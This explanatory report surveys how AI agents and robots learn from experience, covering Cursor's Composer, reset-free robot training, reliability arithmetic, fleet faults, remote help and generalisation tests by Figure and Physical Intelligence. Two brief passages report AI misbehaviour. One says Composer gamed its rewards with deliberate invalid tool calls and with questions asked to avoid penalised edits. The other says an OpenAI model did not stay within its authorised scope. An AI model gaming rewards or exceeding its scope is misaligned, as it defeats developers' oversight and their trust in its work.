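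Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. But Pathways AI, writing after July 2026, still described agents' continual learning as consisting entirely of text files that software inserts into the context. None of these accounts describes a laboratory updating a leading general model from its use, though a laboratory could do so without announcing it.

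Keeping the weights fixed avoids forgetting and also makes a model more predictable. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says of today's models, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He warns that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, which creates security problems.

The clearest exception is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, whose Tab system also learns from users' reactions. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor announced in March 2026 that it was training Composer on the model's interactions with users. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then checks whether the new version has lost any abilities before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

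In a comparative test with real users, Jackson and colleagues found that this training increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that remained in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are small, but they come from everyday use, and the company can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. At first, the training data left out attempts in which it made an invalid tool request, so it learned to make one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and corrected the training.

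Whether Composer counts as a frontier model is debatable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%. But it is a specialised coding model, and Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, according to the company's *Composer 2.5*. The published gains from live use are also for the older Composer 1.5.

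Even Composer's weights stay fixed during a conversation and change only when a new version is released, though releases may be only hours apart. It also learns from all its users together, so the next version won't necessarily follow a habit that one programmer teaches it. A personal preference still has to go into a note.

### Why software learns faster than robots

Composer can improve this quickly because it receives an enormous amount of feedback, most of it within an hour of an edit. Software agents have other advantages over robots too, particularly when they practise in test environments:

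| | Software agent | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Thousands of copies can work at once | Each robot makes one attempt at a time |
| Resets | A program restores an identical starting state | Someone or something has to put the objects back |
| Rewards | A program can often check the result | A person or a trained classifier usually judges it |
| Mistakes | Developers delete the failed copy | Objects and motors can break |
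| Practice and real use | Nearly the same for code | Simulators misjudge contact and friction |

Software agents can practice on a much larger scale than robots. In the Collective Experience Learning experiment, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone in about seven hours. AlphaProof generated 100 million proofs, and the robots would need eight years of nonstop work at that pace to make as many attempts. The tasks are different, but adding computers is much easier than adding robots, workstations and people to reset them.

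Running many attempts quickly also makes difficult tasks learnable. If a policy succeeds 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time, and the training program will have nothing to reinforce. A thousand attempts will almost certainly include at least one success. A developer can run all thousand at once in software, while a robot that takes a minute per attempt needs almost 17 hours, plus the time for resets.

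These advantages are much smaller when software has to deal with the outside world. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. The podcast suggests the reason is that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many agents can repeat it from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each receive a copy of a code project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout. Developers can build imitation shops and email programs, but this takes a lot of work. An agent that orders real goods faces some of a robot's difficulties, since its attempts cost money and a reset means sending the goods back.

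Jackson and colleagues write that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, which is why they train Composer on real users. But each real conversation happens only once, so Composer can't try eight replies to the same person and compare the reactions.

### The argument for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, argue that agents will eventually learn mostly from their own experience. They think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Imitating people also can't produce discoveries that nobody has made yet. A model trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would reason about physics in Newton's terms and would need experiments to get any further. Experience doesn't have these limits, because as an agent improves, it can attempt harder problems and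 produce more useful data.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect software agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, with rewards that measure the consequences of their actions. For example, a cake recipe would be rated by someone who had eaten the cake, not someone who had only read the recipe. If the rater judges the recipe in advance, the agent can't discover one that is better than the rater realises. Users would still set the goals. If someone wanted to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust it according to the user's satisfaction.

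AlphaProof is good evidence for this argument in mathematics, and Composer partly fits it because users' reactions are consequences of its edits. SIMA 2 fits less well because its rewards came from a language model that its developers had calibrated against human preferences. Those rewards are closer to human judgments of the agent's actions than to the consequences of those actions.

All these systems also started with human data. Without training on game recordings, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. This suggests that an agent needs a lot of imitation before its own attempts become useful, though it doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, who expect experience to outgrow human data.

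A more serious difficulty is that an agent in the real world can measure many things but can rarely repeat an attempt under the same conditions. Silver and Sutton list profits, exam results and health data as possible rewards, and a health assistant could observe whether its user slept better this month. But it couldn't repeat the month a thousand times with the same person and different advice. It could pool results from many users, as Cursor does, but those users would differ in other ways too, and each result would take a month to arrive. The methods behind AlphaProof depend on fast, repeatable attempts, so its success is little evidence of how well an agent would learn without them.

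The laboratories are betting that skills learned on easily checked tasks will carry over to tasks that are harder to check. Pathways AI is sceptical, and says that great efforts to make reinforcement learning generalise in this way don't yet seem to be succeeding. Even within software engineering, it finds that models can solve hard problems but are worse than an intern at many matters of judgement.

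Others argue that models may not need to update their weights at all. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, optimists think a model could learn a job by reading a record of six months of work, held in a long enough context. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's argument, because they count any adaptation to experience as learning, including adaptation through the context. Learning this way would avoid the forgetting caused by retraining. But the model would have to find the relevant parts of a very long record, and it would still need another way to learn skills that are hard to pick up by reading.

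Silver and Sutton also think experience can make agents safer, because people can correct a bad reward when they see its effects, though they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee success. Engineers did this with Composer, changing the reward after they noticed that it was making fewer edits. They could do so quickly because feedback arrived within an hour. If a reward measured a user's health after a year, an agent could pursue the wrong goal for months before anyone noticed.

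The argument also applies to robots, since nobody can write down every movement a hand needs to make. But Silver and Sutton concede that learning from the physical world can go no faster than events in it. Their example is drug trials, which more computing cannot finish overnight, and a robot testing whether glue will hold similarly has to wait for it to dry.

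## What people still supply, and how reliability adds up

Slow feedback would matter less if robots could practise day and night unattended. The robots described so far can't do this for long, because people still provide most of the seven inputs listed in the first section. How long a system can run alone depends on how often it needs each input, and even rare failures add up over a working day.

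### The seven inputs in five systems

The table below compares three ways of training robots, one software agent and one commercial deployment. The robot methods are RECAP, which Amin and colleagues used for the espresso robot; Collective Experience Learning (CEL), the fleet method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*; and RAX, in which Huang and colleagues store skills as code. The software agent is LifeSkill, by Mao and colleagues. The commercial deployment is by Ultra, whose robots use Physical Intelligence's models to pack online orders in customers' warehouses. Physical Intelligence (2026) published Ultra's own account of the deployment in *The Physical Intelligence Layer*.

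| Input | RECAP | CEL | RAX | LifeSkill | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Developers choose the task and define success | Developers choose the task and write rules for success | A person gives an instruction and a limit on attempts | A benchmark supplies the tasks | Customers' orders |
| Demonstrations | Tens of thousands of hours in pre-training, then more for each task | Yes, before the fleet practises | No demonstrated actions on the real robots | None while it learns | Training data from Ultra, amount not reported |
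| Reward labels | People judge every attempt | Operators label every attempt | The agent inspects the outcome | An automatic checker | Not reported |
| Resets | People | Operators | People | Software | Not reported |
| Corrections | On some tasks | Before the fleet practises, none afterwards | Nobody steers the robot, but an operator can give advice | None | A remote team |
| Recovery from faults | Technicians repair the robots | Software restarts failed processes, operators repair hardware | The agent revises its program, sometimes with an operator's help | No hardware to repair | The remote team handles mistakes, repairs not reported |
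| Decision to retrain | Developers start each round | Automatic within a run that people start | The agent decides when to edit its code | Automatic after each batch of tasks | Developers train each new version |

RAX needs the least human input of the three robot training methods because it requires neither demonstrated actions nor human steering. LifeSkill needs even less, but only because the benchmark's developers wrote the tasks and the checker in advance. An agent doing ordinary office work would rarely have a program to check whether each job was done properly.

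An entry of "none" can also leave out earlier human work. In the successful attempts kept from the correction stage before CEL, people controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded time on phone packing. The share ranged from 40% on phone charging to 75% on the vase task. In the new data that the same researchers collected for their own version of RECAP, people controlled the robot for 4.5% of the recorded time on phone packing and between 2% and 21% on the other tasks.

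Replacing corrections with labels still saves a lot of skilled work. An operator who may have to take over must watch the robot continuously and steer it well, while someone labeling an attempt only has to look at the result. But people had to label and reset all 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot run, so this simpler work grew with the fleet.

Commercial developers also still decide when to retrain. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), which announced a service for outside companies, describes its partners' usual routine. They collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot and use the failures to choose what data to collect next. The service makes this cycle faster, but people still run it. One partner, Almond, spent four days on this cycle before its robot could smooth the edges of spacers, which are parts used to build the robot.

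### Resets and reset-free learning

Each reset may take only seconds, but a person who has to do one for every attempt must stay as long as the robot practices. Researchers have therefore tried for years to make robots learn without resets.

One approach trains a second policy to undo what the first one did. In the network-cable example, one policy would plug the cable in, and the other would pull it out and put it back on its mark. Each has its own reward:

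task policy: 1 if the latch clicks, otherwise 0

reset policy: 1 if the cable is back on its mark, otherwise 0

The robot alternates between the two policies and learns from both. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists two systems that work this way, Leave No Trace and the later MEDAL++. The training program can also stop an attempt when the reset policy's value function predicts that the robot is about to push the cable somewhere it can't retrieve it from.

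Another approach arranges tasks in a loop, so that each one ends where another begins. A robot that has moved a cup from the table to the shelf can practise moving it back. In 2021, Abhishek Gupta and colleagues used such tasks to teach a robot dexterous manipulation. ReLMM applied reset-free learning to a mobile robot that learned to drive around and handle objects without manual help. Dropping an object on the floor need not interrupt this kind of practice, because the robot can pick it up next.

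In 2021, Archit Sharma and colleagues published EARL, a benchmark of simulated tasks with very few resets. Existing methods performed worse as resets became rarer. Without regular resets to return it to situations where success is possible, a robot may push an object into a corner and spend hours there. A method called VaPRL addresses this by choosing useful starting states for practice.

By 2026, several groups were using language models to automate resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset program from existing tools for recognising objects and planning movements. One task is inserting a graphics card into a computer's motherboard. To reset it, the program locates the board and slot, grips the card, checks the grip by measuring torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. The program detects when a step fails and tries again. According to Huang and colleagues,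 *ENPIRE* combines automatic resets, practice and policy training in one loop on a fleet of two-armed robots.

Other groups have automated the loop in different ways. *Find Something You Can't Do* uses models that interpret images to run it. It also describes Robot-Trains-Robot, in which one robot resets the scene, supplies rewards and protects a humanoid while the humanoid learns. The problem is still open, and researchers are building new tests for it, such as *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without separate episodes.

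People still reset the scene for RECAP and CEL because some tasks are much harder to undo than to do. After each phone-packing attempt, someone has to return a phone case to its stack and a manual, cable and charger to their racks. Ground coffee can't be turned back into beans, so an espresso robot needs fresh supplies whatever its policy learns. A warehouse partly avoids the problem because the next order brings new items and nobody has to unpack the last one.

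An automatic reset also has to be extremely reliable to replace a person overnight. A robot that practises one cycle a minute completes 720 cycles in 12 hours. If one cycle in 100 leaves the object out of reach, the robot will stop after an average of 100 minutes. To get through nine nights out of ten without help, it can fail this way only once in about 6,800 cycles.

### How failures multiply over many steps

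The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a task. Suppose a task has n steps and the robot completes each one with probability p, regardless of what happened before. Then

chance of completing the whole task = pⁿ

If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the whole task to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time (0.9^(1/100)).

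| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When failures are rare, the chance that the whole task fails is roughly the number of steps times the failure rate per step. A task ten times as long therefore needs one-tenth the failure rate per step to be equally reliable.

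For the same reason, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate of a long task. The rules for phone packing in *Learning from Fleet Experience* list ten steps, from picking up the phone case to closing the box. If all ten were equally difficult and independent, the rise in overall success from 79.2% to 98.3% would correspond to a rise of only about two points per step, from 97.7% to 99.8%.

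### When steps affect each other

The steps of a real task rarely fail independently. Suppose a robot does a 100-step task once a day, and its only problem is a dirty camera that ruins every step on one day in 100. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time on average, but the robot completes the task on 99% of days, compared with 37% if steps failed independently. A shared cause concentrates the same number of failures in fewer attempts.

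The simple formula overestimates success when mistakes carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a robot places a charger correctly 99% of the time after a straight grasp and 80% of the time after a crooked one. If one grasp in ten is crooked, the placing step succeeds 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.1% of the time. A developer who tested placing only after straight grasps would use 99% instead and overestimate the success rate of the whole task. Multiplying the rates is correct only if each step's rate is measured in the situations that earlier steps actually produce.

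Recovery makes long tasks much more feasible. Let f be the chance that a step fails, and u the share of failures that the robot can't notice or undo. If it gets one retry after every other failure, then

remaining failure rate per step = f × [u + (1 − u) × f]

With f = 1%, the results for a task with 100 steps are:

| Failures the robot can't notice or undo | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| All of them | 37% |
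| Half | 60% |
| One in ten | 90% |
| None | 99% |

If the robot can't recover from one failure in ten, even unlimited retries barely improve on the 90%, because most of the remaining failures are ones it can't fix. Developers then gain more by helping the robot notice mistakes earlier or avoid irreversible ones. RAX has done some of this itself. Huang and colleagues report that after the robot hit a cabinet, the agent added a check for free space before every turn of the robot's base.

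The phone-packing results already include some recovery from missed grasps. The robot may try again after closing its gripper on nothing, but a third miss in a row ends the trial. If a grasp missed 10% of the time and the misses were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 1,000. But a robot that has misjudged where the object is may miss in the same way each time, so retrying probably helps less than this.

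### What 118 successes in 120 trials establish

The 98.3% success rate at phone packing comes from 118 successes in 120 trials. The Wilson method calculates its 95% confidence interval as

(s + z²/2n ± z × √[s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z = 1.96. The interval runs from about 94.1% to 99.5%, so the true failure rate could plausibly be between one in 17 attempts and about one in 220.

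That range matters for autonomy because it covers both a robot that usually gets through most of a working day without a mistake and one that almost never does. Packing 100 phones takes a little over five hours at 3.2 minutes each, the median length of a training attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of packing all 100 without a failure is 19% at the observed success rate, about 60% at the top of the range and 0.2% at the bottom.

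Showing that a robot is highly reliable takes many more trials. If a robot has no failures in n trials, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. Establishing a success rate of at least 99.9% would therefore take about 3,000 successes in a row. One robot packing phones would need about 160 hours of continuous work to make that many attempts, while the 96 robots, which together finished 24 attempts a minute, could make them in about two hours. Large fleets could therefore help developers measure rare failures as well as reduce them.

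The interval accounts only for chance variation between trials, so the success rate could fall outside it with a different phone box or table arrangement.

### Faults in a fleet of 96 robots

A good policy can't help if the robot's battery is flat. *Learning from Fleet Experience* recorded every fault in the 96-robot run, which lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour's break. There were 30 incidents on 22 robots:

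| Cause | Incidents | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Computers or network | 19 | 15 minutes |
| Joints, battery, sensors or chassis | 9 | 8 minutes, with one lasting 72 |
| Robot not ready, for example switched off | 2 | not reported |

Some incidents shared a cause. For instance, one computer ran out of memory and stopped four robots within two minutes of each other. When the researchers grouped incidents that began within two minutes of one another, they counted 19 separate events, or one every 22 minutes across the fleet. The robots lost 8.3 of about 660 robot-hours to faults, or 1.3%. A single robot would have roughly one incident per day of continuous operation, which a factory with technicians could tolerate more easily than a household could.

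The loss stayed small because the software restarted only the affected robot's process and let the others carry on. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet, the share of time left for practice would have been

1 / (1 + number of robots × fault events per robot-hour × restart time)

With 96 robots, 0.0288 events per robot-hour and a restart time of ten minutes, this gives 68%. With 1,024 robots it would be 17%, because faults would occur more often and each would stop more robots. Restarting robots individually keeps the expected loss at 1.3% for any fleet size, as long as each robot doesn't fail more often in a larger fleet. These figures come from a model, but the researchers also replayed the recorded attempts with a ten-minute restart after every fault, and the fleet completed 74% as many attempts.

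Even with automatic restarts, people had to repair hardware and reset the scene before a robot could resume. The four robots that stopped when their computer ran out of memory at 17:17 did not rejoin the run.

Faults were also a minor reason for robots standing still. All 96 robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. Outside that break, an average of 65 were moving at any moment, so the fleet spent about a third of its time waiting. This was mainly because of resets and other pauses, during which the robots depended on operators.

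### Remote help in commercial robots

Companies can put a robot to work before it is fully reliable if someone can take over remotely. Ultra says that a remote team steps in when the model has trouble, and that a robot packed customers' orders for a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy". Ultra doesn't define the figure. If it is the share of time without human control, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could be one long intervention or 200 five-second corrections, and the short corrections would be much more disruptive for whoever had to respond.

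The cost depends on how many robots one person can support. At 96.4% autonomy, 20 robots would need 0.72 of a person's time on average. But if each robot needed help at random moments, two or more would need it at once 16% of the time, and a single operator would have to keep at least one waiting. The operator also needs time to understand each scene before acting. Raising autonomy from 96.4% to 99% would therefore have a large effect on costs, even though customers might barely notice the difference.

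Ultra's figure comes from one shift that the company chose to show, so it doesn't establish the usual rate. In the same publication, Weave, which folds laundry in a laundromat and other businesses around San Francisco, gives a more direct measure by counting how often remote specialists intervene in each full load. Including Weave's own data in the model's pre-training halved the number of interventions and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%. Weave and Ultra wrote these accounts themselves, and both have a commercial interest in the results.

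Remote help also supplies training data. Ultra uses recordings of these interventions to improve the next version of its model, so its remote workers provide both corrections and demonstrations. If each new version needs less help, each worker can oversee more robots. This is a reasonable business plan, but it relies on people throughout, and a customer who sees only the robot may greatly overestimate its autonomy. Physical Intelligence describes a wheel loader from the company Actor that loads a dump truck with no operator inside, but someone may still supervise it remotely.

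Household robots use the same arrangement. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered buyers sessions in which an employee would guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do. To get those chores done, owners have to give up some privacy, since the remote worker sees rooms such as their bedroom rather than parcels in a warehouse. For such a robot, the number of remote sessions per week would be a more useful measure of progress than a success rate on selected chores.

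### Human help in long software tasks

Software agents don't need anyone to pick up a dropped cable, but they still need help with long tasks. Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had required human intervention. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agents succeeded, but it does mean that their success rate without help was less than half their success rate with help available.

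A rough calculation shows what this could mean for longer work. Suppose half of six-hour tasks need no intervention and the need for help arises at a constant rate. An agent would then complete a 40-hour task without help with probability

0.5^(40/6) ≈ 1%

Since more than half of the tasks needed help, the true figure could be even lower. But interventions may cluster at the start, when a person clarifies what they want, in which case longer tasks wouldn't need proportionally more. Interventions also take very different amounts of time. Answering a question about the goal takes a minute, while finding an error the agent made three hours earlier may take most of an afternoon.

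Many long tasks have no automatic checker like LifeSkill's. An agent that misunderstands a request in the first hour can spend the next seven building on the mistake, much as a robot's crooked grasp can spoil a later step. Regular tests help for the same reason retries help a robot, but only with mistakes the tests can detect.

People also supervise software agents to keep them within the limits of their assignment. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A higher success rate wouldn't remove the need for this supervision, because an agent can complete its task and still do something unauthorised along the way.

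## Unfamiliar places and long tasks

A robot is most likely to need help when it encounters something new. Most of the robots described so far were tested on the task they had practised, with the same kinds of object and in much the same surroundings. A household robot would start work in a home it had never seen, and many household jobs take longer than the few-minute tasks that robots usually practise.

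### New objects, places, tasks and bodies

Roboticists say that a policy generalises if it works in conditions that were missing from its training. For a robot that has learned to fold towels on one table, those conditions could be new in four ways:

| What is new | Example | What the policy has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A thicker towel | Where to grip it and how it will bend |
| Place | A cramped bedroom | Where to stand and what to ignore |
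| Task | Wrapping a present | Which movements to make, and in what order |
| Robot body | Longer arms with different grippers | Which joint commands produce the right movement |

A policy's success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence that it will handle another, because each kind changes different parts of the problem. In an unfamiliar bedroom, towels fold the same way and the same joint commands move the gripper to the same point. On a robot with longer arms, those commands would miss the towel. A request to wrap a present could require movements the policy has never made, even in the same room and on the same robot.

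### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), the company's previous model, Helix 02, had learned from data collected in the places where the robot would later work. The new model, Helix 2.5, had no data from the test homes.

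Helix 2.5 started with random weights and learned first from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the videos come from a smartphone app and wearable cameras. More than 86,000 people take part each week, and Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, about 2,100 people must be recording at any moment on average, and each participant must record for about four hours a week.

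Figure then trained the model on three chores, using data from other locations. The company calls the test "zero-shot" because the homes and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, though it had trained on the chores themselves. Each chore had its own version of the network, which stayed fixed across all 30 homes.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the scoring rules, which Figure set before the trials:

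| Chore | Requirements | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy | 56 (40%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels in a basket, each with its corners within an inch of each other, with at most three minutes per towel | 87 (62%) |
| Make the bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with at most a minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 (67%) |

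The robot completed 237 of 420 trials (56%). Partly finished chores earned no credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. That rule doesn't cover every kind of help. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which staff scattered the objects and a person handed the robot the basket.

The robot may have scored lowest on the toys because there were so many of them. If its success with each of the 14 toys didn't depend on the others, 40% success on the whole task would mean that it handled each one correctly 94% of the time. By the same calculation, 62% with four towels would mean 89% per towel.

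Figure also tested an identical network that had learned from the same chore data but not from Index. It succeeded in 9% of trials (Леви gives 8.3%). The gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the recordings of people clearly helped the robot cope with new homes. But Figure tested both policies only in unfamiliar homes. To find out how many failures came from unfamiliarity and how many from the difficulty of the chores, it would have to run the same trials in the places where it collected the chore data.

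Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, similar to those that let developers of language models forecast what more data will bring. It trained the model on four amounts of Index data, each twice the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with every doubling. The first three results predicted the fourth very closely. However, the scaling law describes prediction error, not how often the robot finishes a chore. A network can predict most movements better and still fail at the moment of grasping, so Figure can't use the law to forecast how much data would bring success to 90%.

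Two competitors criticised the result. Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His company reports that its model succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, though each attempt involved one garment rather than four towels. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, argued that the numbers prove imitation learning does not generalise, because a system that generalises works every time in a new place.

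Ensslen's definition is too strict to be useful, since a rise from 9% to 56% would not count as progress. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, because an owner whose robot fails at almost half its chores has to check all of them. Figure seems to accept this. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

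Helix 2.5 also needed half as much chore data as Helix 02, according to 智东西. This suggests that broad earlier learning reduces the data needed to teach new chores, which is one requirement of cumulative learning. But a fourth chore would still need its own data and another round of training, so the results from the 30 homes are evidence only about new places and objects.

### New tasks and a new robot for π0.7

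Physical Intelligence's general model, π0.7, matched specialist policies on familiar tasks such as making espresso. Ai and colleagues also tested it on the two kinds of novelty that Figure didn't: tasks for which they had deliberately collected no data, and a familiar task on an unfamiliar robot.

The unfamiliar robot was a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Most of the data on folding laundry came from a smaller, lighter two-armed robot, and none came from the UR5e pair. The industrial arms are longer and heavier, have different grippers, and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. A policy that copied the smaller robot's movements would approach the cloth from the wrong angle.

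A second network gave the model pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. It generates them from the current camera images and the next instruction, such as "fold the left sleeve", to show where the cloth and grippers should end up. The system makes a new picture whenever the instruction changes, or after four seconds. A picture can show details that are hard to put into words, such as how a gripper should hold the fabric, and using these pictures clearly improved folding on the new robot.

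π0.7 folded T-shirts on the UR5e arms with an 80% success rate. Ten expert operators, who had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they steered the robot through the same task. On average, they had spent 375 hours steering robots of various kinds. The policy also changed its technique. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the larger robot π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits those arms better.

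This is strong evidence that a skill can transfer to a different body. The comparison with people covers only their first attempts, though, so the result is less impressive than it looks. An operator would probably improve over the next few shirts, while the policy's weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

The model could also carry out some short new tasks from an instruction alone, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones. For tasks that had several stages and took up to five minutes, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person had to coach it with one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer".

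Ai and colleagues then used the records of this coaching to train a high-level policy, which chooses the next instruction based on the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far. On five tasks, π0.7 did about as well with instructions from this policy as with instructions from a person. Coaching made it much easier to teach the robot these tasks because nobody had to steer its arms, but somebody still had to know the steps and talk the robot through them.

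The model was less reliable in new conditions. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot, so its failure rate at least doubled.

To find the source of this ability, they also retrained the model without a fifth of its data. Removing the fifth with the most varied tasks hurt its performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth. A developer who wants a robot to handle new tasks should therefore collect recordings of many different tasks rather than more recordings of the same few.

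### The dispute over the air fryer

Physical Intelligence presents the air-fryer task as a case of compositional generalisation, which means combining familiar skills to do something unfamiliar. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company searched the training data and found only two episodes in which one of its robots closed an air fryer, plus some recordings in DROID, a public dataset made with a different robot arm.

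The Decoder found a closer match in the DROID recordings than that description suggests. In one recording, the arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. This is most of the task, except that the task uses a sweet potato instead of a bottle. The company replies that these episodes are "quite different" from what its mobile robot does.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The model had to adapt what it learned from a single arm to a robot with two arms on a moving base, and to a different object, so it can't have replayed the recording. But the robot and the object changed more than the task did. The model also failed without coaching, so the person supplied the order of the steps, which is a large part of combining skills.

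Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data, nobody can say for certain which tasks the model has never seen. They argue that compositional generalisation consists of "remixing" known skills, and that in practice it makes little difference whether a behaviour is truly new. That is correct for someone who wants a sweet potato cooked, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the robot will manage next. If the model needs a close match somewhere in its data, it will fail on appliances that nobody has recorded, and a buyer can't find out in advance which ones those are.

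The company could test this by removing every recording of an air fryer, retraining the model and repeating the coaching. If performance hardly changed, the model had not depended on those recordings. Retraining a large model is expensive, but Ai and colleagues already did it to measure the value of varied data.

### What weak generalisation costs in a pharmacy warehouse

Even a robot that does one task in one building may need to generalise, because the objects it handles can change. Understanding AI (2026) describes a visit in May to a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse where a Galbot robot takes boxes off a shelf and drops them into a chute for delivery workers. It took around 40 seconds per item, though Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. The company had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse added.

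The place, the task and the robot stayed the same, and only the object changed. Even so, having to train the robot on each new product makes its cost depend on how often the stock changes, as well as on how many orders it fills. Suppose training takes an hour per product. For a painkiller that customers order 100 times a day, the warehouse recovers that hour quickly. For a rare medicine with 24 orders a year, the robot does only 16 minutes of work a year after an hour of training. The warehouse would do better to leave such products to a person, but then it needs both a person and a robot.

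Understanding AI adds that companies have already used conventional machines to automate most of the individual tasks that justify a lot of effort. Robots that learn therefore have to prove useful in work that varies, where weak generalisation limits them most.

### Why long tasks need more than reliable steps

Tasks that robotics companies call "long" would seem short to a person. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes unloading and reloading a dishwasher as probably the longest and most complex task that a humanoid had completed autonomously. The robot performed 61 actions in four minutes. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure published no error rate and didn't say how many attempts the footage took.

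A robot can run for many hours without doing a long task. According to Infobae, Helix 02 also ran a logistics operation for 200 hours, but such work usually repeats a short cycle, and a robot that moves parcels doesn't need to remember the one it moved an hour ago. In a long task such as rebuilding an engine, what the mechanic does in the third hour depends on what happened in the first.

The previous section's calculation of how small failures multiply over many steps assumes a fixed list of steps and a robot that always attempts the right one next. In a long task, the robot has to keep track of which step comes next. A pot of soup looks the same before and after someone adds salt. A policy that chooses its action from the current camera image alone must behave the same way in both cases, so it risks either salting the soup twice or leaving it unsalted. Better control of the salt shaker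 wouldn't fix this. FetchMan's policy had a mild form of this problem when it had to infer from one moment's images whether to keep walking or start grasping.

The robot also has to notice when something has gone wrong. Some failures are visible at once, as when the robot in the Helix 2.5 demonstration missed the last object, changed its angle and tried again. Others stay hidden for a long time. If a robot leaves a dowel out of a cabinet, it may not notice until the last panel doesn't fit, and then it has to work out which earlier step went wrong.

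Finally, the robot has to change the plan. It may need to take off two panels that it attached correctly, insert the dowel and put them back, although the original list of steps included none of this. A robot can be excellent at attaching panels and still fail to detect when it should remove one.

### Physical Intelligence's memory method

The simplest form of memory would be to keep every camera image, but there would soon be too many to process. Three cameras that each save one image per second produce 2,700 images in 15 minutes, and the policy would have to process all of them several times a second.

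In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method called Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM), which stores recent and older events differently. Together, the two kinds of memory make the choice of action depend on more than the present:

action ~ π(a | images from the last few seconds, notes on earlier events, instruction)

The short-term part keeps images. π0.7, which uses this part of MEM, receives up to six earlier images from each camera, taken a second apart. An encoder compresses them, together with the current image, into the amount of data that one image would normally take up. The earlier images let the robot see that an object has just slipped or that a drawer is still moving. During training, the developers hide the earlier images 30% of the time, so the model also learns to work without them.

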